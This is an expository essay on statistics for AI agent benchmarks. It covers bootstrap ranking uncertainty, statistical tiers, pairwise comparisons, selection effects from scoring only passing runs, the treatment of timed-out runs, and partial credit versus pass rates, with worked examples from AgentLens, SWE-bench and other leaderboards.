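Someone who will use only one model can skip the coefficients and check how much worse their model would be if they chose it by the wrong ranking. Among the AgentLens models, it would be only slightly worse, because the two leaders are about one point apart on either score.

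### Resampling tasks to measure chance

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks that its builders could have included. The bootstrap imitates the effect of choosing others by drawing new samples from the tasks already in hand. For the 47 AgentLens tasks, the procedure would be:

1. Draw 47 tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take every model's runs at each drawn task, repeating them if the task was drawn more than once.
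3. Recalculate each model's pass rate and mean quality, rank the models both ways, and calculate tau.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and record the results.

One set of draws gives an interval for each score, each rank and tau: the middle 95% of the results for that quantity. Step 2 keeps the models paired, so if a draw contains many hard tasks, every model is scored on them.

For a story-generation benchmark, *What Comes Next?* (2026) resampled 900 test items 20,000 times. The leading system came first in 88% of the resamples, though this is not the probability that it is really the best. Its rank interval was 1 to 2, and the runner-up's was 1 to 4. The interval for the difference between their scores included zero.

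*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, reports uncertainty from resampling tasks and from resampling runs. Resampling tasks shows how much a score might change on another reasonable set of tasks, while resampling runs captures only the variation in an agent's behavior on the existing set. To judge which model is better, the benchmark uses paired tests, which compare two models task by task.

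More runs per task cannot make up for having too few tasks. *OpenGameEval* (2026) gave 13 models 16 attempts at each of 84 programming tasks in a game engine, but it could reliably detect only differences of at least 9.2 percentage points between a typical pair of models. AgentLens has fewer tasks and far fewer runs per task.

Tasks that share a codebase may not be independent, which would make the intervals too narrow. OpenGameEval's tasks share 11 game worlds, so OpenGameEval repeated the analysis by resampling whole worlds. The standard errors grew by only 6% on average, and no conclusion about the leaderboard changed. The same check would make sense for SWE-bench, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories.

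Ranks need more care than scores because a tiny change in either score can swap two nearly tied models, and the ordinary bootstrap can misjudge this uncertainty. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) therefore draws fewer tasks in each resample than the benchmark contains, and reports the probability of each model landing in each place. It also corrects for the winner's curse, in which the top model's score tends to be too high because the model has probably had some luck.

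Each interval also covers only its own model. If eight independent intervals each have a 5% chance of missing the true rank, the chance that at least one misses is 34%. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes these marginal intervals from simultaneous ones, which are usually wider but designed to be correct for all models at once. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes one way to build simultaneous intervals, which is to test every pair of models, correcting for the number of tests, and then count the significant differences. For example, a model with two others significantly above it can be third at best.

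An interval for tau is harder to interpret. Random error in either score shuffles models that are close together, so tau would usually be below 1 even if the two true rankings were identical. A useful baseline is how well each ranking agrees with itself when the tasks change. One can split the tasks into random halves, rank the models by pass rate in each half and calculate tau between the two rankings, then do the same for quality. If the pass-rate ranking from one half agrees much better with the other half's pass-rate ranking than with the other half's quality ranking, chance is not the main reason pass rate and quality disagree. Dong and colleagues found a split-half agreement of about 0.8 for several scores on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimization contests, although their 95 models varied widely in ability.

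Sahoo and colleagues report no intervals for the models' scores or ranks, but they released every run's score, so others could calculate the intervals. The published totals alone allow a rough estimate if one treats the runs as independent. Opus 4.5 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 1.1 points of pass rate, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 7, so their order could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o trails Opus 4.6 by 42 points, with an interval from about 34 to 51.

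For quality, the share of passing runs in the Lucky and Ideal tiers suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points. GPT-4o's 6.7-point lead over Opus 4.6 would then have an interval from about 4 to 10. Its quality leads over GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-4.1 are larger, and it trails both by at least 25 points in pass rate. Runs at the same task tend to have similar results, so these intervals may be too narrow, but all three reversals would remain even if the intervals were twice as wide. Chance could explain several of the 13 discordant pairs, including the swap at the top, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o ranks above these three models in quality.

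### Tiers instead of places

A benchmark can report tiers of statistically indistinguishable models instead of ranking each one separately. Dong and colleagues form tiers by working down the ranking. The top agent leads the first tier, and each agent below it joins until one is significantly worse than the leader. That agent then leads the next tier.

An ordinary significance test would create too many tiers, because the walk involves many comparisons and the leader, as the best of many agents, may have been lucky. Dong and colleagues instead use a step-down max-T test, which handles all pairs together. For each pair, they divide the mean difference per task by its standard error to get a *t*-statistic. They then shuffle the agents' names within each task, to simulate all the agents being equally good, and record the largest *t* among all pairs. They repeat the shuffle many times to estimate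 how large the largest *t* tends to be by luck alone.

An observed difference counts as significant only if it exceeds 95% of those maxima. The "step-down" part then sets aside the pairs that passed and repeats the test on the rest with a slightly lower threshold. The method limits the chance of even one false split to about 5%. In simulations with ten equal agents, the rate was 3% to 6%. A simpler correction that covered only the comparisons made during the walk produced false splits in 11% to 24% of cases.

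On SWE-bench Verified as of September 1, 2026, the top ten agents formed a single tier. Their scores spanned 3.6 percentage points, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier, with no significant difference between any two agents. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents on desktop computer tasks, the top agents formed two tiers, a leading pair and a tied group below it, but only seven of the top ten had the per-task results needed for the comparison. No agent on any of the three leaderboards was significantly better than the one directly below it.

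The test can detect differences of a useful size. On SWE-bench Verified, it detects a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, and it sorted ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten tiers. But adjacent entries in the current top ten differ by at most 1.4 points.

The number of tiers is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues resampled the SWE-bench tasks, the top ten agents split into two tiers in 59% of the samples. Two agents in the same tier may also not be equally good. An agent in the middle may be indistinguishable from both the best and the worst member, even though those two differ from each other. None of these tests accounts for faulty verdicts, which can also swap agents with adjacent ranks.

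### Huang's pairwise procedure

A buyer often wants to compare two agents rather than rank a whole leaderboard. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether public results justify calling one agent better than another. The analyst first specifies the mix of tasks that matters and checks that both agents have runs on all of it. The analyst then weights the results to match that mix, calculates an interval for the difference between the agents, and compares the difference with a practical margin, which Huang sets at two percentage points.

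Each comparison gets the first of these five labels that applies:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | At least one agent has no runs on part of the target. |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert labels and a weaker automatic verifier pick different winners. |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the difference is smaller than the margin. |
| Target-sensitive | Changing the task mix reverses the winner, or changes the difference by clearly more than the margin. |
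| Stable | None of the above. |

AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded runs by web agents, illustrates the first two labels. One of its four agents, based on Llama 3.3, has no runs on the visual web tasks, so a comparison that includes those tasks is unsupported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by expert judgments, but GPT-4o ranks first when GPT-4o-mini is the judge. These models all date from 2024 and early 2025.

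For SWE-bench Verified, Huang's target weights each of the 12 repositories equally, whereas the official score weights each task equally. A submission using Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks, and one using ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8%. Weighting repositories equally changed the scores to 76.8% and 78.0%, which reversed the order. But each new score has an interval about 15 points wide, and the data do not show which submission is better under either weighting.

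Most of the top ten are in the same position. Of the 45 pairs, 39 were underpowered, five were stable and one was target-sensitive. Reweighting moved the estimated difference by at least two points in 31 pairs, but the uncertainty was usually too large to draw a conclusion from the change.

Even the five stable pairs are weak evidence. Huang calculated those intervals for one pair at a time. With 45 intervals at the 95% level, about two would exclude zero by chance if all the agents were equal. When Huang used simultaneous intervals for all 45 pairs, no difference was clear, which matches Dong and colleagues' result. The single-pair intervals suit someone who chose two agents to compare before looking at the leaderboard.

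Huang also tested the labels on simulated data with known answers. In 300 trials of each of five scenarios, the procedure gave the right label between 95.7% and 100% of the time. An earlier rule for target sensitivity, which ignored uncertainty, identified a stable winner only 84.3% of the time.

The label "underpowered" is somewhat misleading because it implies that more data would settle the question, but it also covers differences too small to care about. If one agent is truly half a point better than another, a larger benchmark could establish the difference without making it worth acting on.

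The same logic is useful for comparing a pass-rate ranking with a quality ranking. One can test each pair of models on both scores and count a reversal only if each score has a clear winner and the winners differ. Quality needs its own margin, because two points on a process score have no obvious equivalent in pass rate.

### Leading agents solve the same tasks

The leading agents on SWE-bench Verified tie partly because they succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the published verdicts for 134 submissions made between 2023 and 2025 in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 tasks can distinguish between them.

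The top two submissions each solved 396 tasks, 378 of which were the same. Their results differ on only 36 tasks, and each agent solved 18 of those.

Liu and colleagues measure the overlap with a nesting coefficient, the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger agent also solved. Among 16 leading submissions, the median was 0.935. It would have been 0.774 if each agent's solved tasks had been a random set of the same size. Combining agents therefore adds less than one might hope. The top ten together solved 449 tasks, compared with 396 for the best one alone.

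This overlap could arise if many tasks were broken, so that agents passed or failed them regardless of ability. The researchers checked this against difficulty estimates that human annotators made before any of these agents existed. The annotators had rated 49% of the tasks that all ten agents solved as taking less than 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the tasks that none solved. Real differences in difficulty therefore seem to explain much of the overlap, although some tasks may still be faulty.

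Liu and colleagues compared neighboring agents in the ranking with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. If the two agents were equally good, those tasks should split about evenly. Neighbors in the top 30 typically disagreed on 61 tasks, but the total number they solved differed by only one. With 61 disagreements, the difference would have to be about 15 tasks, or three percentage points, to be significant, and none of the 29 neighboring pairs came close to that.

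Removing the tasks that everyone passes or fails would not help separate neighboring agents. Keeping only the 209 tasks that separated at least some of the top 20 widened the spread of scores in the top 30 from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but neighbors still did not differ significantly, because McNemar's test already ignores tasks on which both agents have the same result. Adding more tasks of the same kind would be impractical, since separating a typical pair of leading neighbors would take roughly 26,000. Far fewer would be needed if the agents' disagreements favored one agent more consistently.

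The result applies to a group of similar agents, not to the SWE-bench method in general. On the original 2,294-task test set, the 24 submissions scored between 0.2% and 52.6%, and the same statistical test separated 14 of the 23 pairs of adjacent submissions.

The analysis also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because each submission has only one run per task. When a team submitted the same model in the same harness more than once, the scores typically differed by 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, which is larger than the spread of scores in the current top ten. Some of that difference is probably due to changes in the harnesses between submissions.

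Tier sizes depend heavily on the method. Liu and colleagues put eight of the top 30 submissions in the first tier when they used uncorrected tests, and 19 when they corrected for multiple comparisons. Dong and colleagues put 23 in the first tier. All three results come from nearly the same data, so calling an agent "top tier" means little without giving the rule that produced the tier.

With these ties, a low tau does not necessarily mean that the two measures conflict. If ten agents are equally good at passing tests, their order by pass rate is mostly luck, and tau between that order and any quality ranking will tend to be near zero. A quality score might still separate those agents. In AgentLens, by contrast, the low tau comes mainly from models with large differences in pass rate, such as GPT-4o and Opus 4.6.

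## Quality of successful runs or of all runs

In the AgentLens study, the quality scores for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 are averages over passing runs only (conditional quality), so failed runs don't affect them. GPT-4o's score covers 73 of its 209 runs (35%), while Claude Opus 4.5's covers 196 of its 223 (88%).

Whether quality is averaged over successful runs or all runs matters if passing and failing runs differ in more than their test results. When only successful runs count, a model that passes only easy tasks avoids low grades for messy work on hard ones. This is a selection effect, because the runs in the average are not a fair sample of the model's runs.

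Per-attempt quality, the mean over all of a model's runs, avoids the problem. The two averages are related by

$$E[Q] = p\,E[Q \mid \text{pass}] + (1-p)\,E[Q \mid \text{fail}]$$

Per-attempt quality, *E*[*Q*], is the mean quality *Q* of all runs, and conditional quality, *E*[*Q* | pass], is the mean quality of the runs that pass. A ranking by conditional quality ignores both the pass rate, *p*, and the quality of the failing runs.

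### How selection can reverse an order

Suppose two models, S and W, each attempt five easy tasks and five hard ones, with one run per task.

| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Conditional quality | Per-attempt quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 passes, quality 80 | 5 passes, quality 50 | 65 | 65 |
| W | 5 passes, quality 75 | 5 failures, quality 30 | 75 | 52.5 |

S does better work on both kinds of task and passes twice as many, but W leads by ten points on conditional quality because it fails the hard tasks and the average includes only passed ones. If W had passed the hard tasks with work of the same poor quality, its conditional quality would have fallen from 75 to 52.5.

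Comparing the models only on tasks that both have solved removes the selection between tasks, but not the selection between runs of the same task. It correctly ranks S ahead on the easy tasks, by 80 to 75. But suppose both models attempt one task four times. S passes every time, with grades of 85, 75, 65 and 55. W passes once, when it happens to open the right file first, and gets an 80. Its three failures get 40 each. W leads on conditional quality by 80 to 70, even though both models have solved the task. Over all four runs, S leads by 70 to 50.

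### Quality on the tasks that all eight models solved

On the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, Sahoo and colleagues found that all eight models kept their places in the quality ranking. GPT-4o scored 63.8 and Opus 4.6 scored 58.4, a gap of 5.4 points compared with 6.7 on the full set. Across all 47 tasks, they found no correlation between a task's difficulty, measured by its share of failing runs, and the mean quality of its passing runs (*r* = 0.00). Both results suggest that GPT-4o's third place is not due to an easier set of tasks.

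The missing correlation is the weaker evidence, because the mix of models that pass can change with difficulty. If most passes on the hardest tasks come from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, their high scores could hide a decline in quality within each model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found a reversal of this kind in the length of coding agents' runs. Across many tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones, since all 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks. But when different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps.

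The 22-task result is also still affected by selection between runs. A model needed only one pass at a task for the task to count, and most models had four or five tries. GPT-4o's score still excludes its failed runs on those 22 tasks. Its passes may be unevenly spread, with several on an easy task and one on a hard task.

### Quality over every attempt

AgentLens can grade failing runs too, so Sahoo and colleagues also calculated per-attempt quality. The last column of the table below shows the share of all runs that passed without being Lucky Passes, a separate calculation based on their published figures. Numbers in parentheses are ranks.

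| Model | Pass rate | Quality of passing runs | Quality of failing runs | Per-attempt quality | Non-Lucky pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) | 55.5 | 64.9 (2) | 87.4% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) | 57.7 | 66.1 (1) | 85.9% (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) | 42.4 | 53.5 (3) | 62.8% (3) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) | 37.4 | 49.5 (5) | 52.1% (4) |
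| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) | 34.6 | 46.6 (8) | 46.0% (5) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) | 37.7 | 47.1 (7) | 38.8% (7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) | 39.3 | 47.8 (6) | 39.6% (6) |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) | 47.1 | 52.8 (4) | 33.5% (8) |

When models are ranked by per-attempt quality, GPT-4o drops from third to fourth, 0.7 points behind Opus 4.6. Kendall's tau between the quality and pass-rate rankings rises from 0.07 to 0.43.

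Part of that rise comes from the ten-point bonus that AgentLens includes in its score for passing. Over all runs, the bonus adds ten times the pass rate to each model's average, which is 8.8 points for Opus 4.5 and 3.5 for GPT-4o. Without it, GPT-4o is third again, with 49.3 points to Opus 4.6's 45.8, and tau is only 0.29.

Removing the bonus also allows an estimate of the selection effect. GPT-4o's process score is 53.4 over its passing runs and 49.3 over all its runs, so leaving out the failures raises it by about four points. Selection favors the weaker models, with an increase of three to six points for each of the five models with the lowest pass rates, about one point for Opus 4.6, and close to zero for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

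Scoring only successful runs explains about half of GPT-4o's lead over Opus 4.6, which shrinks from 6.7 points to 3.5 when failed runs are included. It explains none of GPT-4o's 8.7-point lead over GPT-4.1, because leaving out failed runs raises both models' scores by about four points. GPT-4o's failed runs also score higher than those of every model except Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so by AgentLens's standards it works in a fairly orderly way even when it doesn't solve the task.

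### How much a failed run is worth

Per-attempt quality still penalizes failure only lightly. A failed GPT-4o run scores 47.1 points on average, about three-quarters of the average for a successful one. Someone who needs working code might consider a failed run worthless, or even harmful if finding the fault takes time.

If every failure scores zero, a model's score is its pass rate multiplied by its conditional quality. GPT-4o then comes last with 22.1 points, and the ranking matches the pass-rate ranking except that Sonnet 4.5 (58.5) is ahead of Opus 4.5 (58.2).

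If all failures are given the same score, GPT-4o overtakes GPT-4.1 when that score is above about 43 points, and Opus 4.6 when it is above about 51. Opus 4.6's successful runs average 56.7, so ranking GPT-4o above it means treating a failure as nearly as good as a typical Opus 4.6 success.

The non-Lucky pass rate is stricter still, because it excludes both failures and the passes with the weakest process. It equals *p*(1 − *L*), where *L* is the Lucky share of a model's passes. Opus 4.6 loses the most, falling from 77.3% to 62.8%, but stays third. The only change from the pass-rate order is that Gemini 2.5 Pro moves ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex by less than one percentage point, a gap that chance could easily produce.

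| Treatment of failed runs | GPT-4o's rank | Tau with pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 | 0.07 |
| Graded on process alone | 3 | 0.29 |
| Graded on process, with ten extra points for each pass | 4 | 0.43 |
| Scored as zero | 8 | 0.93 |
| Scored as zero, along with Lucky Passes | 8 | 0.93 |

Pass rate and conditional quality rank 13 pairs of models in opposite orders, but only one pair remains reversed when failed runs score zero. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from leaving failed runs out of the quality score, rather than from differences among the passing runs. Including the failed runs with a process grade instead of a zero does not remove the disagreement.

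Some of the agreement in the last two rows comes from multiplying pass rate by conditional quality. The highest pass rate is 2.5 times the lowest, while the highest conditional quality is only 1.2 times the lowest, so the pass rate largely determines the order of the products. The same would happen with any quality score that varied as little. These rows therefore can't show that process is unimportant.

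### What medical statistics does with missing outcomes

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure quality of life in a trial and some patients die before the measurement. They call it truncation by death. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, shows with an invented trial how badly a comparison of survivors can mislead. The patients fall into four groups, according to what would happen to them with and without the treatment:

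| Group | Share of patients | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | none |
| Survive only if untreated | 20% | none | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | none | none |

The treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also improves quality of life by 200 points for patients who would survive either way, the only group whose quality of life can be compared with and without treatment. But treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors average 750, so the treatment appears to lower quality of life by 50 points. A third of the treated survivors would have survived either way, and the treatment saved the other two-thirds. Many of the patients it saved are frail, and they lower the average. Passing hard tasks can lower a strong coding model's conditional quality in the same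 way.

Principal stratification sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. The survivor average causal effect is the effect among patients who would survive under either one. It is difficult to estimate because each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can tell which survivors would also have survived under the other. The data from Rubin's trial are compatible with any effect from −200 to 200. Two common simplifying assumptions narrow the range to between −50 and 0, but both are false in this example, so the range excludes the true value. A measurement taken before treatment can help. With a baseline health score that nearly identifies the four groups, Rubin recovers the correct effect.

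For agents, the tasks correspond to the patients and the two models to the treatments. Researchers can give both models the same task from an identical starting point, which a doctor cannot do with two treatments and one patient. If each model always passed or always failed a given task, researchers would know which tasks both models can solve, and the shared-task comparison would be exactly right.

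But agents vary from run to run. When GPT-4o passes a task on its second try, no corresponding run of Opus 4.6 shows whether it would have passed that time too. The matching group of runs therefore cannot be identified, as in a trial. A stricter comparison could use only tasks that both models pass on every run, so that no observed run is excluded for failing. However, it would cover mostly easy work and would need enough runs per task to make "every run" meaningful.

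Even a perfect estimate for the shared group may not help with a decision. In *Causal Inference for All*, Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026) argue that the survivor average causal effect has seen limited use partly because it describes a hidden and often healthier group, not the patients a doctor has to treat. Someone choosing a coding agent has the same problem because they don't know in advance which of their tasks both models would pass.

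Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, compare four ways of handling deaths, each of which answers a different question. All four have rough counterparts for agents:

| Approach | In a trial | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Principal stratum | Compare patients who would survive either way | Compare runs that both models would pass |
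| Composite | Give death a value, such as zero | Score failures as zero |
| While alive | Use measurements up to the time of death | Grade the work up to the point where the run went wrong |
| Hypothetical | Estimate quality of life if nobody had died | Estimate quality if every run had passed |

The composite approach is the simplest for agents, and *Accelerate Bench* uses it by giving incorrect programs a speed score of zero. Rubin objects that assigning a value to death mixes facts with a value judgment, and that patients would disagree about the value. This objection is weaker for a failed run, because a buyer can often estimate how much money and time it wastes. But these losses vary between buyers, so no single value suits everyone. The hypothetical approach is the least convincing in both fields. *The estimands framework* points out that researchers usually cannot specify how the patients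 would have avoided death.

Pham and colleagues applied all four approaches to a trial of two radiotherapy schedules with 686 patients, nearly 40% of whom had died by the eighth week. The estimated difference in quality of life ranged from −2.75 to −4.04 on a 100-point scale, and every 95% interval included zero. The choice of approach made little difference in this trial, where about the same share of patients died under each schedule. Comparing the survivors is valid when a treatment has no effect on who survives.

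Conditional quality, which counts only successful runs, is generally a reasonable way to compare models with similar pass rates, such as Opus 4.5 (87.9%) and Sonnet 4.5 (86.8%). It is a poor way to compare either with GPT-4o. Even similar pass rates don't guarantee a fair comparison, because two models can pass equally often on different tasks.

The analogy is imperfect because a patient who has died has no quality of life to measure, while a failed run still has a trajectory and often a code change that someone can grade. Researchers can therefore choose whether to include failed runs when they measure process and product quality. They have to leave failed runs out only for measures that require a correct program, such as its speed.

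### Timed-out and missing runs

Pass rates can also have a selection effect if a benchmark leaves some runs out of the denominator. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests agents on 70 questions about professional spreadsheets, with five attempts per question. It excludes attempts that end in an error, including failures at the model's provider and attempts that reach the 60-minute time limit. If an agent passes two attempts, fails one and runs out of time on two, its pass rate for that question is 67%, not 40%. Attempts that reach the 200-turn limit count as failures, because the benchmark grades them as empty responses.

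*EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. It discards any attempt interrupted by a timeout or execution failure and repeats the task until an attempt finishes cleanly. The score therefore estimates how often an agent succeeds when it finishes. If an agent finishes half of its attempts and passes 60% of those, its expected score is 60%, but a user who runs it once has a 30% chance of success.

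Neither paper reports how many attempts it excluded for timeouts, so the effect on those two leaderboards is unknown. On other benchmarks, it could be large. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the command-line benchmark. More than half of the failed runs were timeouts. The share was 68% in the Claude Code harness and 18% in Gemini CLI, and timeouts were most common among the weakest agents. If two agents each passed 40% of their runs and had these two shares of timeouts among their failures, dropping the timeouts would raise their pass rates to about 68% and 45%, creating a 23-point gap between agents that passed equally often.

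When an agent times out, Terminal-Bench still tests the work it has done, and 11.8% of these runs pass. Some of these agents may have finished the task and been checking their work when time ran out. Counting every timeout as a failure would slightly underestimate how often agents succeed, but excluding all timeouts would overestimate it by much more.

The time limit also affects the ranking. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, a simpler harness the benchmark provides for all models. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between the harnesses shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of the original difference was in speed rather than in the ability to solve the tasks. Speed may still matter to a user, but a pass rate under one fixed limit does not distinguish it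 from ability.

Other benchmarks try to separate the agent's failures from equipment failures. Accelerate Bench counts timeouts and running out of memory as failures, but replaces runs that a faulty connection or server interrupted. To obtain 768 scored runs from eight agents, its developers had to continue or replace 345 others, 215 of them because the connection to the model failed. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer systems, repeats a run only if the setup fails before the agent starts. After that, an agent that breaks its environment so badly that the tests can't run gets zero. Without this rule, a failing agent could get another try by breaking its environment.

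Some developers count runs that break for technical reasons as failures by the agent. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, records crashed and missing runs as failures and describes this as the conservative choice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers business workflows, treats connection and system errors as unsuccessful runs. This practice removes the incentive to discard inconvenient runs, but it can penalize a model for technical problems at its provider.

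Replacing runs lost to equipment faults is fair if the faults are unrelated to how the runs were going, but sometimes they are related. A long run has more chances to lose its connection than a short one, and agents tend to take longer on hard tasks. If only the long runs at a task are likely to be lost, their replacements will tend to be shorter and may succeed more often.

In their breakdown of failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues filtered out about 27% of the original runs as infrastructure errors. When the outcomes of such runs are unknown, counting them all as failures and then all as passes gives lower and upper limits on the pass rate. An agent that passed half of the remaining 73% would have a pass rate between about 37% and 64%. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, but the range shows how much the result depends on assumptions about the missing runs.

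*From Evidence to Action* (2026) makes the problem visible by reporting coverage, the share of planned runs that received a score. In one comparison, it also counts every unscored run as a failure. Its main evaluation had full coverage, and its additional experiments scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs. Counting the 11 unscored runs as failures, rather than leaving them out, can lower the overall pass rate by only about half a percentage point.

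## All-or-nothing passes and partial credit

In AgentLens, most of the disagreement came from leaving failed runs out of the quality score. Two rankings can also differ when both include every run and use the same grades. A partial-credit score averages the grades, so it reflects how far each run fell short, whereas a pass rate only counts the runs that reach a threshold.

### Ten criteria and two orders

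Suppose each task has ten criteria of equal weight, and a run passes only if it meets all ten. Model A meets each criterion with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Its mean partial-credit score is 0.90, and it passes 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, of its runs. Model B meets all ten criteria in 60% of its runs and five in the rest, so its mean score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A leads by 10 points on partial credit, and B leads by 25 points on pass rate. The two measures would rank the models differently even with perfect grading and unlimited runs.

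Model A often misses narrowly. It meets exactly nine criteria in 39% of its runs, so lowering the bar by one criterion reverses the order:

| Criteria needed to pass | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 9 | 74% | 60% |
| 8 | 93% | 60% |
| 7 | 99% | 60% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 60% |
| 5 or fewer | nearly 100% | 100% |

Model A's mean score of 0.90 is the average of its pass rates at the ten possible bars, from one criterion to ten, and B's 0.80 is the average of B's. For a score *S* that can take any value from 0 to 1, the average becomes an integral over the bar *b*:

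$$\text{mean score} = \int_0^1 P(S \ge b)\,db$$

The mean partial-credit score is therefore the average of a model's pass rates at every threshold, while a reported pass rate uses only one threshold. If one model has the higher pass rate at every threshold, it also has the higher mean score, so the two rankings agree. They can disagree only if the models' pass rates cross, as A's and B's do when the threshold rises from nine criteria to ten.

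A crossing like this one comes from a difference in spread, here a standard deviation of 0.09 for A's scores and 0.24 for B's. A wide spread helps a model whose mean is below the bar, because some of its runs still pass, and tends to hurt a model whose mean is above the bar. With the bar at seven criteria, both means are above it, and A passes 99% of its runs while B passes 60%.

### How clustered failures raise the pass rate

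For a given mean score, the pass rate rises as misses cluster in fewer runs. A mean of 0.90 on ten criteria is compatible with any pass rate from 0% to 90%. The pass rate is 0% if every run misses exactly one criterion, and 90% if one-tenth of the runs miss all ten and the rest miss none. Model A's 35% lies in between because its misses are independent.

The number of criteria affects pass rates most when failures are scattered across runs. A model that meets each criterion independently with probability 0.9 would pass 66% of its runs with four criteria, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. A model that fails every criterion in a tenth of its runs and meets every criterion in the rest would pass 90% however many criteria there are. Splitting a rubric into finer criteria can therefore change a ranking by pass rate even if the models' work stays the same.

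In practice, failed checks cluster strongly within tasks. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three agents that search documents and write reports. Each of the 70 management consulting tasks had about 15 yes-or-no checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 58.2% of the checks on average. If the checks were independent and equally hard, it would pass them all on about one task in 3,000, but it passed them all on 14.3% of tasks.

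That was the highest rate of the three agents, although OpenAI's o3-deep-research passed slightly more checks on average (60.2%). Asthana and colleagues note that the best model on APEX-Agents, which has only about four criteria per task, met all of them 24.0% of the time. Their explanation is that the chance of passing every check falls exponentially with the number of checks. That holds for independent checks, but theirs are far from independent, so a longer list should lower the pass rate much less.

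The results from *MyPCBench*, which tests personal assistants on a simulated desktop, follow the same pattern. Its 184 tasks have an average of 6.5 criteria each. The last column below is a rough estimate of what the perfect rate (the share of runs that meet every criterion) would be if each model's failures were independent and all criteria were equally hard.

| Model | Rubric score | Perfect rate | Perfect rate if independent |
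|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 39.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 42.5% | 7.6% | under 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.0% | 2.7% | under 1% |

Failures cluster partly because agents stop too early. An agent that never opens one of the apps it needs fails every criterion about that app. Such linked failures leave more runs perfect than the same number of scattered failures would, so they slow the fall of the perfect rate relative to the rubric score. The paper instead gives them as the reason the perfect rate falls faster.

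All six models rank in the same order on rubric score and perfect rate, but the gaps between them differ. The two Qwen models are 35.5 points apart on rubric score and only 4.9 points apart on perfect rate, because the larger one often completes part of a task but seldom all of it.

The order does change on the 22 tasks that involve seven or more apps. GPT-5.5 completed one of them perfectly (4.5%) and the larger Qwen model completed none, but Qwen had the higher rubric score, 28.3% to 19.5%. Giving the same Qwen model a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard raised its rubric score from 39.0% to 42.5% but lowered its perfect rate from 10.3% to 7.6%. That drop is only five tasks, with one run each, and the paper draws no conclusion from it.

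### Moving the bar on 77 everyday tasks

In November 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues reported in *EverydayBench* how much their ranking depends on the bar for passing. They ran 23 configurations once on each of the benchmark's 77 tasks. Each configuration is a model in a harness at a set level of reasoning effort. The rubric for a task divides the work into an average of 4.3 components, such as a comparison table or a written recommendation. An LLM judge scores each component from 1 to 5, but gives every component zero if the output has the wrong format.

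The overall score is the weighted average of the component scores, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. A run passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. With four equally weighted components, scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 come to exactly 85% and pass, while four 4s come to 80% and fail. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 54.5% of tasks. Across all configurations, 32.3% of runs passed.

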